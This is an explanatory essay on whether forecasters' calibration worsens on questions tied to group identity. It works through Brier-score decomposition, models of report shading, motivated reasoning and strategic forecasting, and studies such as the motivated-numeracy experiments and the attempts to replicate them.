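# Does forecaster calibration degrade on questions carrying social identity stakes?

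## What calibration is and how a group stake would show in it

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the events they give a 70 per cent chance will happen. On a minority of forecasting questions, the answer also marks the forecaster as a member of a party, a profession or a school of thought, and calibration may be worse on those questions. The problem is relevant to predictions about elections and economies, and to the very different probabilities that experts give to disasters from artificial intelligence (AI).

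Two questions from 2026 show the contrast. Democrats and Republicans wanted different answers to "Will the Democrats win a majority in the US House of Representatives in November?", but neither side had a stake in "Will El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, emerge between May and July?" (A question about global temperatures would be a poorer choice, because climate change also divides people into groups.) The two questions were about equally hard. The US weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), gave El Niño an 82 per cent chance. On 19 June, according to CryptoSlate's *Which party will win the House in 2026?*, traders on the prediction market Polymarket were paying 80.5 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the Democrats won. The likelier outcome happened in both cases. CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) reported the Democrats' win, and NOAA's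 *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a very strong El Niño.

People tended to expect the party they supported to win the House. In November 2025 the polling firm YouGov (2025) found that 80 per cent of people backing Democratic House candidates expected a Democratic majority and 5 per cent a Republican one. Among people backing Republican candidates, 68 per cent expected a Republican majority and 8 per cent a Democratic one. In February 2026, when YouGov (2026) asked which party would win the most votes, 80 per cent of Republicans who identified with Donald Trump's MAGA movement named the Republicans, against 44 per cent of other Republicans. Asking people to set aside their preference does not seem to remove this tendency. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters who would win "regardless of who you want to win", over 70 per cent of those in each party still expected their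 own party to win the House.

These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If every respondent thought the Democrats had an 80 per cent chance, all of them would name the Democrats, and the poll would show 100 per cent. To measure calibration, researchers need stated probabilities and many outcomes to compare them with.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Accuracy is how close forecasts come to outcomes overall. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

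Suppose parties A and B fight ten contests. A is the favourite in the first five and wins four of them. It is the underdog in the last five and wins one. Four forecasters state the chance that A wins each contest:

| Forecaster | First five | Last five | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 |
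| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Leans to A | 90% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | +0.10 |

The middle columns come from a standard split of the Brier score, which MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives in a few lines. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one bin. Then

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration term.

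Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event. A won five of ten, so it is 0.25 for every forecaster, whatever their skill. Resolution is the average squared distance between the frequency in each bin and the overall frequency. It is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 for the first five contests and (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09 for the last five. A forecaster improves it by telling likely events from unlikely ones. The calibration term, which MacKay calls reliability, is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the frequency in its bin. For the forecaster who leans to A, it is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 in one bin and (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01 in the other, so the score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17.

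A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster correctly alternates between 100 per cent and 0, and another always answers 50 per cent. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25 (lower is better). A group could therefore stay calibrated on charged questions and still lose accuracy by giving vaguer answers.

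The most important comparison in the table is between the last two rows, the overconfident forecaster and the forecaster who leans to A. The overconfident forecaster states probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The one who leans to A states probabilities that are too high for A in every contest, which is a directional bias if that forecaster supports A. Their Brier scores and calibration terms are identical because squaring removes the sign of the error. Only the signed error, the stated probability minus the outcome, distinguishes them, and it does so only because A was the favourite in half the contests. If all ten contests had been like the first five, with A as the favourite, the overconfident forecaster would also have shown an error of +0.10, and nobody could have told overconfidence from loyalty to A.

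Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster's calibration. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ten independent events, each forecast at 70 per cent. The standard error of the success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14, so anything from five to nine successes is compatible with good calibration.

### Identity stakes and outcome stakes

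An identity stake is what a forecaster gains or loses in standing or self-image because an answer signals membership of a group. An outcome stake is what the forecaster gains or loses, in money, career or safety, from the event itself or from other people believing the forecast. A Democratic voter chatting with Democratic friends has an identity stake in the House question. A congressional aide whose job depends on the majority probably has both. A farmer who fears drought has an outcome stake in El Niño but usually no identity stake. The two stakes can also conflict. A party strategist may feel bound to predict victory among colleagues but want volunteers to think the race is close.

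MacKay gives a small, pure case of an outcome stake. The mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships. Leading the first one with a few games to go, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones calculated, so as not to lose the lead. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes p and reports q expects to lose

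p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q equals p. But MacKay cared about coming first, and a prize for first place is not proper. MacKay's beliefs stayed as they were and only the report moved, which is report shading; in motivated reasoning the stake changes the belief itself.

### A gap between groups and an error in one of them

Suppose Democrats on average give a Democratic House an 85 per cent chance and Republicans give it 60. The group gap, the difference between the two averages, is 25 points. The Republicans are 25 points off if the right figure is 85 per cent, the Democrats are 25 points off if it is 60, and each group is 12.5 points off if it is 72.5. The two groups' errors toward their own sides always add up to the gap, but the gap alone doesn't show how much of it is due to each group. On a single question, neither group may have made a real error,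 since two well-calibrated people with different evidence will often disagree.

If the gap between the two groups' average forecasts persists in one direction over many independent questions, both averages cannot match how often the events happen, so at least one group must be erring toward its own side. Only the outcomes can show which group that is.

Calibration degrades, in the sense used here, when a group's average signed error on charged questions leans toward the answer the group favours, and leans further than on neutral questions. Without the neutral comparison, an ordinary habit could be mistaken for loyalty. For example, someone who overrates the chance of any change will overestimate the chances of both El Niño and a change of majority. A higher Brier score on charged questions, with no lean in the errors, is weaker evidence because several causes unrelated to loyalty can produce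 it.

### What else could produce the same pattern

Charged questions may simply be harder. A forecaster who knew the true probability p would still expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0475 for an event at 95 per cent. According to Gelman and colleagues, polarisation should push elections toward even contests. If the charged questions in a study sit near 50 per cent and the neutral ones near 95 per cent, scores on the charged ones will be about five times worse even if group stakes have no effect.

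Researchers have tried to correct for this by scoring people relative to others on the same question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the crowd's median forecast. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the mean score on each question and divides by the standard deviation, because users who choose their own questions can look skilled by choosing easy ones. Both corrections assume the crowd is unbiased. If most of the crowd supports one party, forecasters are measured against that party's bias, and its opponents look bad. MacKay sees no fair way to compare scores across sets of events with different frequencies. Signed error largely avoids this problem, since a calibrated forecaster's expected signed error is zero on both hard and easy questions.

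Groups may also hold different information. In YouGov's February poll, 68 per cent of Republicans thought that Trump had received more votes than Joe Biden in 2020, and 38 per cent of Democrats believed that Kamala Harris had received more than Trump in 2024. Anyone who really holds either mistaken belief will forecast the next election differently. Much smaller differences in information can also change a forecast. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a candidate who needs 51.7 per cent of the vote to win and is expected to get 54 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The candidate's chance of victory is 87.5 per cent. If the expected vote is half a point lower, the chance falls to 81.6 per cent. In this example, two people who read the polls honestly but differ by half a point on the expected vote will differ by about six percentage points on the chance of victory.

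In principle, having little information reduces accuracy without harming calibration, because people who know that they know little can stay close to the base rate. But people who hear mostly good news about their party may not know what they are missing, and their errors will favor that party, just as an identity stake would make them do. Errors in that direction show that a group's forecasts are biased, but not that the stake caused the bias.

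Finally, one election can settle many questions at once. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won the Senate as well as the House, as MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026) reported. If a national swing tips fifty truly even contests the same way, a neutral forecaster at 50 per cent scores 0.25 on each. A forecaster who shades every contest 5 points toward the winners scores 0.45² = 0.2025, and one who shades 5 points toward the losers scores 0.55² = 0.3025. Although the two biases are the same size, the losing side always looks worse after such an election, and the winning side's bias looks like insight.

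The outcomes of weather questions are also linked. NOAA's *Early preparation essential to staying safe all season* (2026) gave a 55 per cent chance of a below-normal Atlantic hurricane season, and the season brought 10 named storms against an average of 14, a pattern typical of El Niño years. But a run of linked weather outcomes does not divide forecasters by party.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, put the effect of clustering into a formula. With N contests in each of T elections, a variance of σ² for a single result and a correlation ρ between results in the same election, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy is

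σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding contests shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. The same algebra applies to signed errors. If ρ is 0.2, fifty contests on one night provide less information than five independent ones.

### How many questions it takes to find a small bias

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2016) reports that thousands of people forecasting hundreds of events over three years were overconfident by 3 per cent, or 1 per cent with training and teamwork. A lean of 5 points would be large by comparison, but still very hard to detect.

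Let the true probability be p, and compare an unbiased forecaster who reports p with a biased one who reports p + 0.05. On a question with outcome X, the biased forecaster's extra Brier loss is

(p + 0.05 − X)² − (p − X)² = 0.0025 − 0.1(X − p).

X − p averages zero, so the expected extra loss is 0.05², or 0.0025. For events near 50 per cent, X − p has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the extra loss has a standard deviation of 0.05, twenty times its mean. MacKay's general bound for comparing two forecasters also gives 0.05.

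Researchers usually want a test that raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no bias (the 5 per cent level) and finds a real bias four times in five (80 per cent power). For that, the average effect has to stand 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, and the number of independent questions is

(2.80 × standard deviation / effect)².

Comparing Brier scores takes (2.80 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² = 56² = 3,136 questions. The biased forecaster's signed error has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so testing whether that mean differs from zero takes (2.80 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 28² = 784 questions.

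The signed-error test uses the full 5 points between the two forecasts. A Brier comparison favours whichever forecast is nearer the observed frequency, so the biased forecaster wins if the frequency strays more than 2.5 points, past the midpoint. Because the Brier comparison has half the distance to work with, it needs four times as many questions. Grimmer and colleagues reach a similar scale in their own calculation. They find that a forecaster who correctly gives 89 per cent in every presidential election needs 647 elections, or 2,588 years, for a 95 per cent chance of a better record than a rival who gives 85.

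Larger biases take far fewer questions to detect. Detecting a lean of 10 points takes 784 questions by Brier score and 196 by signed error, and a lean of 20 points takes only 49 by signed error. Showing that the lean is greater on charged questions than on neutral ones takes more, because both averages are noisy. A 5-point difference requires about 1,570 questions of each kind. These figures all assume independent questions. If each election supplies fifty contests with a correlation of 0.2 between them, matching 784 independent questions would take about 170 elections.

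Recruiting more forecasters does little to improve an estimate of calibration, because a thousand Democrats answering the same hundred questions are still scored against the same hundred outcomes. It does make the estimated gap between groups more precise. When Democrats and Republicans answer the same question, the outcome cancels out of the difference between their errors, leaving only the difference between their forecasts. Researchers can measure that difference precisely with a few dozen questions, before any resolve, but may then need hundreds of outcomes to learn which group is wrong.

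## How a group stake could change a forecast

If a group's forecasts lean toward its own side, its members may be stating probabilities they don't believe, or they may believe probabilities that are wrong. Paying people to be honest can help only if they are misstating their beliefs. Possible explanations for the lean are report shading, motivated reasoning, different prior beliefs, and strategic forecasting for an audience.

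### Shading the report

Consider a forecaster who believes that an event has probability p and has to state a probability q. Their pay falls by s times the squared error. Their group likes high answers, so they also gain b × q in standing, where b is what they would gain by answering 100 per cent instead of 0, in the same units as the pay. If X is the outcome, 1 or 0, the forecaster receives

−s(q − X)² + bq.

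As with the football forecasts, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected payoff is

−s × p(1 − p) − s(q − p)² + bq.

The slope of this with respect to q is −2s(q − p) + b, which is positive when q is low and negative when q is high. The payoff therefore peaks where the slope is zero, at

q = p + b/(2s).

With b = 0.1 and s = 1, the forecaster adds 5 points to their belief, so they report 10 per cent when they believe 5. With s = 5, they add only 1 point and report 6 per cent. If the group prefers low answers, b is negative and the forecaster reports a lower number than they believe. If the formula gives more than 100 per cent or less than 0, they report 100 or 0.

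Shading a forecast slightly barely reduces expected pay, because the squared penalty is nearly flat around the honest answer. Someone who believes 5 per cent and says 10 loses 0.05² = 0.0025 in expected pay and gains 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 in standing. Even under a proper scoring rule, any b other than zero shifts the report away from what the forecaster believes.

The formula assumes that each extra point earns the same approval, but a group might care only about which side of 50 per cent its members' forecasts fall on. Suppose any answer above 50 earns a fixed 0.01 in standing, and s = 1. A forecaster who believes 45 per cent will then say just over 50, since the lie loses only 0.0025. One who believes 30 per cent will answer honestly, since the lie would lose 0.04. Everyone with a belief between 40 and 50 per cent would report just over 50, and everyone else would answer honestly.

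The term b can stand for an identity stake or an outcome stake. Hiding forecasters' names reduces b to zero if the forecaster wants colleagues' approval, but not if they would feel disloyal even when forecasting anonymously. It also does little to reduce an outcome stake, as long as people still act on the forecast.

### Motivated reasoning

A motivated reasoner reports honestly, but the stake has already changed the belief. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, models this in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, is a simple sum: the new log odds are the old log odds plus the strength of the evidence. (The strength is the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not.) Thaler adds a third term:

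new log odds = old log odds + strength of evidence + φ(m₁ − m₀).

Here m₁ measures how attractive it is to believe that the event will happen, m₀ measures how attractive it is to believe that it won't, and φ is the person's susceptibility to such motives. When φ is zero, the person follows Bayes' rule. Otherwise they act as if they had received extra evidence for the answer they like. Thaler wrote the equation for beliefs about whether a news source is truthful, but the algebra is the same for a forecast. Thaler also found in an experiment that people trusted news more when it suited their party.

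If the motive term is 0.7, it roughly doubles the odds. A belief of 5 per cent has log odds of −2.94. Adding 0.7 gives −2.24, which is a probability of about 9.6 per cent.

That is almost exactly the 10 per cent that report shading produced with b = 0.1 and s = 1, so the two could not be distinguished from a single question about an unlikely event. They differ more in the middle of the scale, where someone whose unbiased belief would be 50 per cent reports 55 per cent under the shading formula and 67 per cent under a motive of 0.7. This comparison only works if the stake is about the same size on every question, which is a strong assumption.

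Varying how much forecasters are paid for accuracy is a better test. The motivated forecaster believes 9.6 per cent, so under a proper scoring rule they expect to earn the most by saying 9.6, whether s is 1 or 5. Thaler stresses that people in the model do not distort their beliefs for any purpose. In a rival family of models, people in effect choose comforting beliefs and accept worse decisions in exchange. Higher pay for accuracy means those decisions lose them more money, so it should shrink the distortion, even though the beliefs are sincere. Higher pay might also prompt people to look for more evidence, a possibility Thaler's equation leaves out.

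The motive can also distort a forecast more over time if it affects how the person reads every piece of news. Suppose a person starts at 50 per cent and receives five items of evidence against the event, each worth −0.5 in log odds. Without a motive, they end at 7.6 per cent. If the motive adds 0.7 to the log odds once, through the starting belief, they end at 14 per cent, and enough further evidence would make the difference negligible. If it adds 0.7 with every item, each item moves them up by 0.2 instead of down by 0.5, and they end at 73 per cent.

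### Different priors and poor data

Two forecasters can also disagree along party lines when neither has a stake in the answer. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) explains differences between Republican and Democratic economists' forecasts with a model in which each economist combines noisy data with a prior belief that reflects their politics, and relies more on that belief when the data are noisier.

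The standard formula for combining the two is

forecast = w × data + (1 − w) × prior, with w = τ/(τ + ν),

where τ is the precision of the data (one divided by the variance of its error) and ν is the precision of the prior. Suppose Republicans expect a tax cut to bring growth of 3 per cent, Democrats expect 2 per cent, and both regard their prior as good to within a standard deviation of 1 point. Everyone sees the same data. If the data also have a standard error of 1 point, w is one half and the group gap is half a point. If the standard error is 0.25 points, the precision is 16, w is 16/17, and the gap is only 0.06 points. With a standard error of 2 points, the gap is 0.8.

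Kay and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why they find a partisan gap in forecasts of economic growth but not in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates, which are easier to predict. In Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025), Lakdawala says Republican economists seem to sincerely believe that tax cuts do more for growth. If so, they are not trying to signal anything, but their forecasts can still be badly calibrated, because two priors a full point apart cannot both be right on average.

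It is less clear where the priors come from. In an article about the same research, Lakdawala writes that ideology can influence experts unconsciously, despite strong financial incentives to be accurate. That could describe motivated reasoning just as well. A prior is what someone believed after seeing earlier evidence, so if a motive affected how they read that evidence, it also affected the prior. An economist who came to believe in tax cuts by studying them would make the same forecast today as one who came to believe in them by wanting to.

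Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this an observational equivalence problem. They describe two people who read a scientific report on human-caused climate change and remain sceptical. One discounts the report because its conclusion is unwelcome. The other wants to be accurate but has little trust in scientists, and would have given the report little weight whatever it concluded. Both end up with the same belief. Even a person whose belief moves in the opposite direction from a message may be trying to be accurate, if they think the speaker is well informed but wants to mislead them.

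Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the climate evidence fits both motivated reasoning and distrust of the source. They do not conclude that motivated reasoning is rare. The two explanations have very different practical implications, because a distrustful reader might accept the same finding from a source they consider credible, but a motivated reader would find fault with that source too.

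### Forecasting for an audience

In the fourth kind of model, forecasters care what an audience thinks of their forecasts. Most of these models come from economics, and many predict dishonest forecasts that don't favor any party or interest.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, consider a forecaster who wants to seem well informed. Suppose the public expects growth of 2 per cent and the forecaster's private information points to 4. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3 per cent. An audience that takes this forecast at face value can infer the private information of 4. But the forecaster expects growth of 3, so the private information will probably turn out to be a point too high. To look accurate, the forecaster instead announces 2.5 per cent, which is closer to the public's expectation. The audience then infers private information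 of 3, which matches the forecaster's best guess of the outcome.

Forecasters cannot keep shading their forecasts once the audience sees through it. In equilibrium their forecasts become vague instead, and may reveal only whether growth will be above or below 2 per cent. Forecasters become honest again if the audience can commit to judging them only by the size of their errors.

A contest pushes forecasts the other way, away from the public expectation of 2 per cent. Most rivals' forecasts are near that figure, so if only the closest forecast wins, a forecaster gains by moving further from it. Forecasting slightly above 3 per cent hardly lowers the chance of being right, and it means sharing the prize with fewer people. With the same numbers, the equilibrium formula of Ottaviani and Sørensen gives private information a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5, which raises the forecast to 3.24 per cent.

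Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that publicity can spread forecasts out even when everyone has the same information. In their model, a forecaster's wage is a constant, minus s times the squared error, plus b times the value of publicity. This resembles the shading formula, except that only the forecasters who turn out to be right get publicity, and they split it equally. Suppose publicity were all that mattered, and growth had a 25 per cent chance of being 1, a 50 per cent chance of being 2 and a 25 per cent chance of being 3. A hundred forecasters would then split 25, 50 and 25, because no one could gain by switching. The more employers care about accuracy, the more the forecasts cluster around 2. Laster and colleagues prove that when the probabilities are symmetric, the average forecast is unbiased whether or not employers care about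 accuracy.

None of these motives favours a side. A forecaster whose private information points below 2 per cent will report a higher probability to protect their reputation and a lower one to win a contest. Over many questions the signed errors cancel out, leaving what looks like underconfidence or overconfidence. But the reputational motive can favour a side if the audience is the forecaster's own party. Its members may expect a victory that outsiders consider unlikely, which gives a forecaster who wants to impress them a reason to move toward their view.

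In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) model a directional bias by assuming that the audience rewards optimism. The bias grows with the size of the reward and shrinks as public information improves, much as it does when priors differ. Surprisingly, it also grows with the quality of the forecaster's private information. A well-informed forecaster's predictions follow their private information closely, so they must shift the forecast further to make that information seem slightly more favorable than it was. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with evidence that personal reputation restrains biased analysts.

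Unlike the forecasters in these models, the one in *Biased Forecasts and Voting* (Bizzotto, Cipullo and Reslow, 2024) cares what people do with the forecast. A voter chooses between Leave and Remain, and a forecaster who wants Remain to win publishes an economic forecast for each option. The forecaster's payoff is the probability that the market assigns to their being honest (their reputation), plus a bonus ρ if Remain wins.

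In the paper's main numerical example, the forecaster's reputation starts at 0.95. Suppose the economy would do well under either option. Honest forecasts then give Remain an 85 per cent chance of winning, and a falsely gloomy forecast for Leave raises it to 90 per cent. The market can catch this lie only if Leave wins, because nobody observes how the economy would have done under the option voters reject. The expected loss of reputation is therefore 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the expected gain is 0.05 × ρ, so the lie is worthwhile once ρ exceeds 1.9. A falsely rosy forecast for Remain is much riskier, because Remain will probably win and the economy's performance would then expose the lie. The forecaster starts to tell that lie too only when ρ passes 15.4.

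Bizzotto and colleagues draw three predictions from the model and report that forecasts around the 2016 Brexit referendum fit them. The first is that partisan forecasters lie more about the option that is less likely to win and has more uncertain effects. The second is that they lie more when their forecasts have more influence on the vote. The third is that they maintain the lie just after the vote, because an immediate correction would expose it, and then drop it gradually as they can cite new data as the reason.

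### Telling the models apart

The table shows what each model implies for the lean in a group's forecasts when only one condition changes. The fourth kind of model has two rows because seeking a reputation and seeking influence have different effects.

| Model | Accuracy pay rises | Answers become anonymous | Better information arrives | Forecast gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report shading for standing | Lean shrinks in proportion to 1/s | Lean vanishes if the stake is approval, stays if it is self-image | No change | No change |
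| Motivated reasoning | No change | No change | Lean can persist or grow | No change |
| Different priors | No change | No change | Lean shrinks | No change |
| Reputation or publicity | Forecasts move toward honest ones | Distortion should fade | Depends on whether the information is public or private | More publicity spreads forecasts out, without a lean |
| Influence on a decision | Lean shrinks, but only on forecasts that someone can score | Lean can grow, as lying no longer costs reputation | Lean shrinks if the outcomes become less uncertain | Lean grows |

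Higher pay should reduce the lean if people are misreporting and have no effect if they are sincere. It cannot distinguish motivated reasoning from different priors, since the lean should stay the same under either. Researchers can pay a random half of the forecasters more and compare the group gap in the two halves without waiting for any outcomes. But a small bonus may not tell researchers much. In the shading model with b = 0.1, raising s from 1 to 1.2 cuts the lean only from 5 points to 4.2.

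A smaller gap under higher pay does not prove shading either, because risk aversion can also narrow the gap. Under a squared-error rule, forecasters who dislike risk report probabilities closer to 50 per cent than they believe, and larger sums can strengthen this tendency. If one group believes 40 per cent and the other 60, both groups' reports then move toward 50 and the gap narrows, even if nobody cares about group standing. Thaler avoids this problem by paying participants in chances of winning a fixed $10 bonus.

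Hiding forecasters' names should reduce distortion whether they shade their forecasts to win approval or to protect a professional reputation, so an effect of anonymity would fit either model. Finding no effect would be hard to interpret because, according to industry experts cited by Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters often send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. Anonymity could even increase distortion by people who want to sway a decision, because it protects them from exposure, though averaging the answers reduces each person's influence.

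The best way to distinguish motivated reasoning from different priors is to see how groups respond to new information. If two groups differ only in their priors, good data should bring their views closer together, while the views of motivated groups may stay as far apart or diverge further. As Druckman and McGrath's example shows, this test works only if both groups trust the source equally.

Comparing questions that are already easy to predict with ones that are hard is less useful, because a larger lean on the uncertain ones fits both different priors and a forecaster who lies to influence a vote. Those two explanations differ in how influence should affect the forecast. An economist with a sincere prior should make the same forecast whether a thousand people read it or a million, but one trying to sway voters has more reason to lie to the million. Reputation can even make forecasts more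 honest when the outcome is uncertain. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people who wanted to seem well informed were more likely to report truthfully when there was more uncertainty, as the theory predicts. Because the public had little expectation of the outcome, they had less to gain from shading their reports toward it.

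## Experiments on politically charged facts

Psychologists can test how group stakes affect people's reading of evidence by showing them the same table of numbers under different labels, though they cannot rerun an election with different stakes. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which tests the identity-protective cognition thesis. According to the thesis, some factual claims become signs of loyalty to a group, and people then interpret evidence about those claims in ways that keep their views in line with the group's.

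According to this argument, someone who is mistaken about climate change loses nothing by it, because one person's votes and purchases are too few to affect the climate or the law. But they may lose friends, trust and even work if they disagree with the people around them. Kahan and colleagues think very few facts divide people this way. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics work or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation.

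A rival explanation is that people disagree about such facts because they don't understand the science. If so, Democrats and Republicans who are good with numbers should disagree less than those who aren't. If people instead use their skills to defend their group's position, those who are good with numbers should disagree more. That would be a problem for forecasting, because tournaments and expert panels tend to select people with these skills.

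### One table as skin cream and as gun control

In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 US adults a numeracy test and one of four versions of a problem. In one version, medical researchers had tried out a new cream for skin rashes, with these results after two weeks:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who didn't. The correct answer was worse, since 75 per cent of those who used the cream got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't (107 out of 128). The cream can seem to work if you look only at the counts, because 223 is much larger than both 107 and 75, the number of users who got worse. But more than twice as many people used the cream as went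 without, so the right comparison is between rates.

In another version the researchers swapped the two column headings, so that the same numbers favoured the cream. The gun-control versions also used these numbers, but the rows represented cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime fell or rose. Depending on the headings, the correct reading was either that the ban reduced crime, which the researchers expected liberal Democrats to welcome, or that it increased crime, which they expected conservative Republicans to welcome.

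Across all versions of the problem, 59 per cent of participants answered incorrectly, which is worse than chance. On the skin-cream versions, politics made no difference but numeracy helped a great deal, and 75 per cent of the most numerate tenth were right. On the gun-control versions, only 57 per cent of the most numerate tenth were right.

Kahan and colleagues then used a regression model to estimate how much more often partisans found the correct answer when it suited their side. The advantage was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy. They think the gap is wider because numerate people use their skill selectively. The quick reading of the table is always wrong, and on this account numerate people accept it when it suits their side, just as less numerate people do, but look harder and find the right answer when it doesn't. In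 the model, when the correct answer suited their side, high numeracy made Republicans 21 points more likely to find it and Democrats 32 points more likely. High numeracy made no clear difference for either party when the correct answer went against their side.

The 20-point difference between the numerate and the less numerate has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36 points. That is weak evidence for such a surprising claim, and other researchers soon tried to repeat the result.

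### Attempts to repeat the result

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent team that had replicated the effect, in Australia, six that had failed to and three that had mixed results. They put a study by Persson and co-authors (2021) in the mixed group. That study was a replication with about 3,000 participants, and it was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had committed to their analysis in advance. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, it found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of politics.

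Kahan disputed some of these failures. In emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told Ballarini and Sloman, who had reported one of them in 2017, that their study was not comparable with the original because the samples differed in size and in how widely participants varied in numeracy and politics. The objection is fair in principle, since researchers cannot learn much about what numeracy does from a sample in which nearly everyone is about equally numerate.

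Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice the original sample, and confirmed with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw the original study's numbers applied to gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the results leaned against the original finding. People with below-average numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for people with above-average numeracy.

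Skill does not seem to make partisans more biased. The new study is much better evidence on this than the original, because it used a representative sample twice the size. It also found a moderate bias towards welcome answers at all levels of skill.

Even that bias does not appear on every charged topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) tested 1,114 people with similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. The differences between Democrats and Republicans were small and not statistically significant on any of the four topics. The two parties had quarrelled bitterly over all of them, so public conflict is apparently not enough to make people misread a table.

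Much of the difficulty may come from the arithmetic. Yu and Opfer showed half of their 1,000 participants the same numbers drawn as shaded lines of equal length instead of in a table. The lines raised the share of correct answers from 43 to 56 per cent, and they helped as much when the problem was about skin cream as when it was about gun control.

### Loyalty or surprise

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) further object that numerate people may be relying on their existing beliefs about a topic rather than on what their party wants. Suppose a numerate Democrat glances at the table and concludes that a gun ban increased crime. That conclusion is unwelcome, but it is also surprising if she expected the ban to work, and people sensibly recheck results that surprise them. Since most Democrats who would dislike the result would also be surprised by it, the experiment cannot easily distinguish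 party loyalty from surprise.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of politics from that of prior beliefs by measuring both. After the analysis controlled for prior beliefs, people were still 8 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics. They were a further 6 points more accurate when it matched what they already believed. Prior beliefs therefore don't account for most of the political effect.

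Yu and Opfer, by contrast, found no sign that numeracy increased the effect of political identity. When they instead sorted people by their prior attitude to the question, numerate people did show the selective pattern, for skin cream as well as gun control. Nobody's standing depends on skin cream, so an identity stake cannot be the cause there. But this analysis was unplanned, and on the skin-cream problem people were right only 37 per cent of the time when the data agreed with their expectations and 61 per cent of the time when they didn't, the reverse of what either loyalty or ordinary prior belief would produce. Politics was also only weakly related to views on gun control in this sample, so the test of political identity was weak.

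The observational equivalence problem that Druckman and McGrath describe also affects studies in which knowledge, rather than numeracy, seems to increase bias. In one experiment they discuss, Bolsen and Druckman told people about the scientific consensus on climate change. The message moved Democrats and Republicans who knew little about politics or science, but it did not move knowledgeable Republicans, who may have been defending their party or may have distrusted climate scientists.

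Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, distinguishes politically motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which prior beliefs bias how people weigh evidence. To isolate the effect of identity, Kahan recommends keeping the evidence the same and changing only which group it appears to favour. In a 2013 experiment, Kahan gave people a short reasoning test and asked whether it was a good measure of open-mindedness. Some first heard that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others heard that sceptics do. Participants rated the test more highly when they had heard that their own side scored higher. The effect was equally strong on the left and the right, and strongest among people who had scored well on the test.

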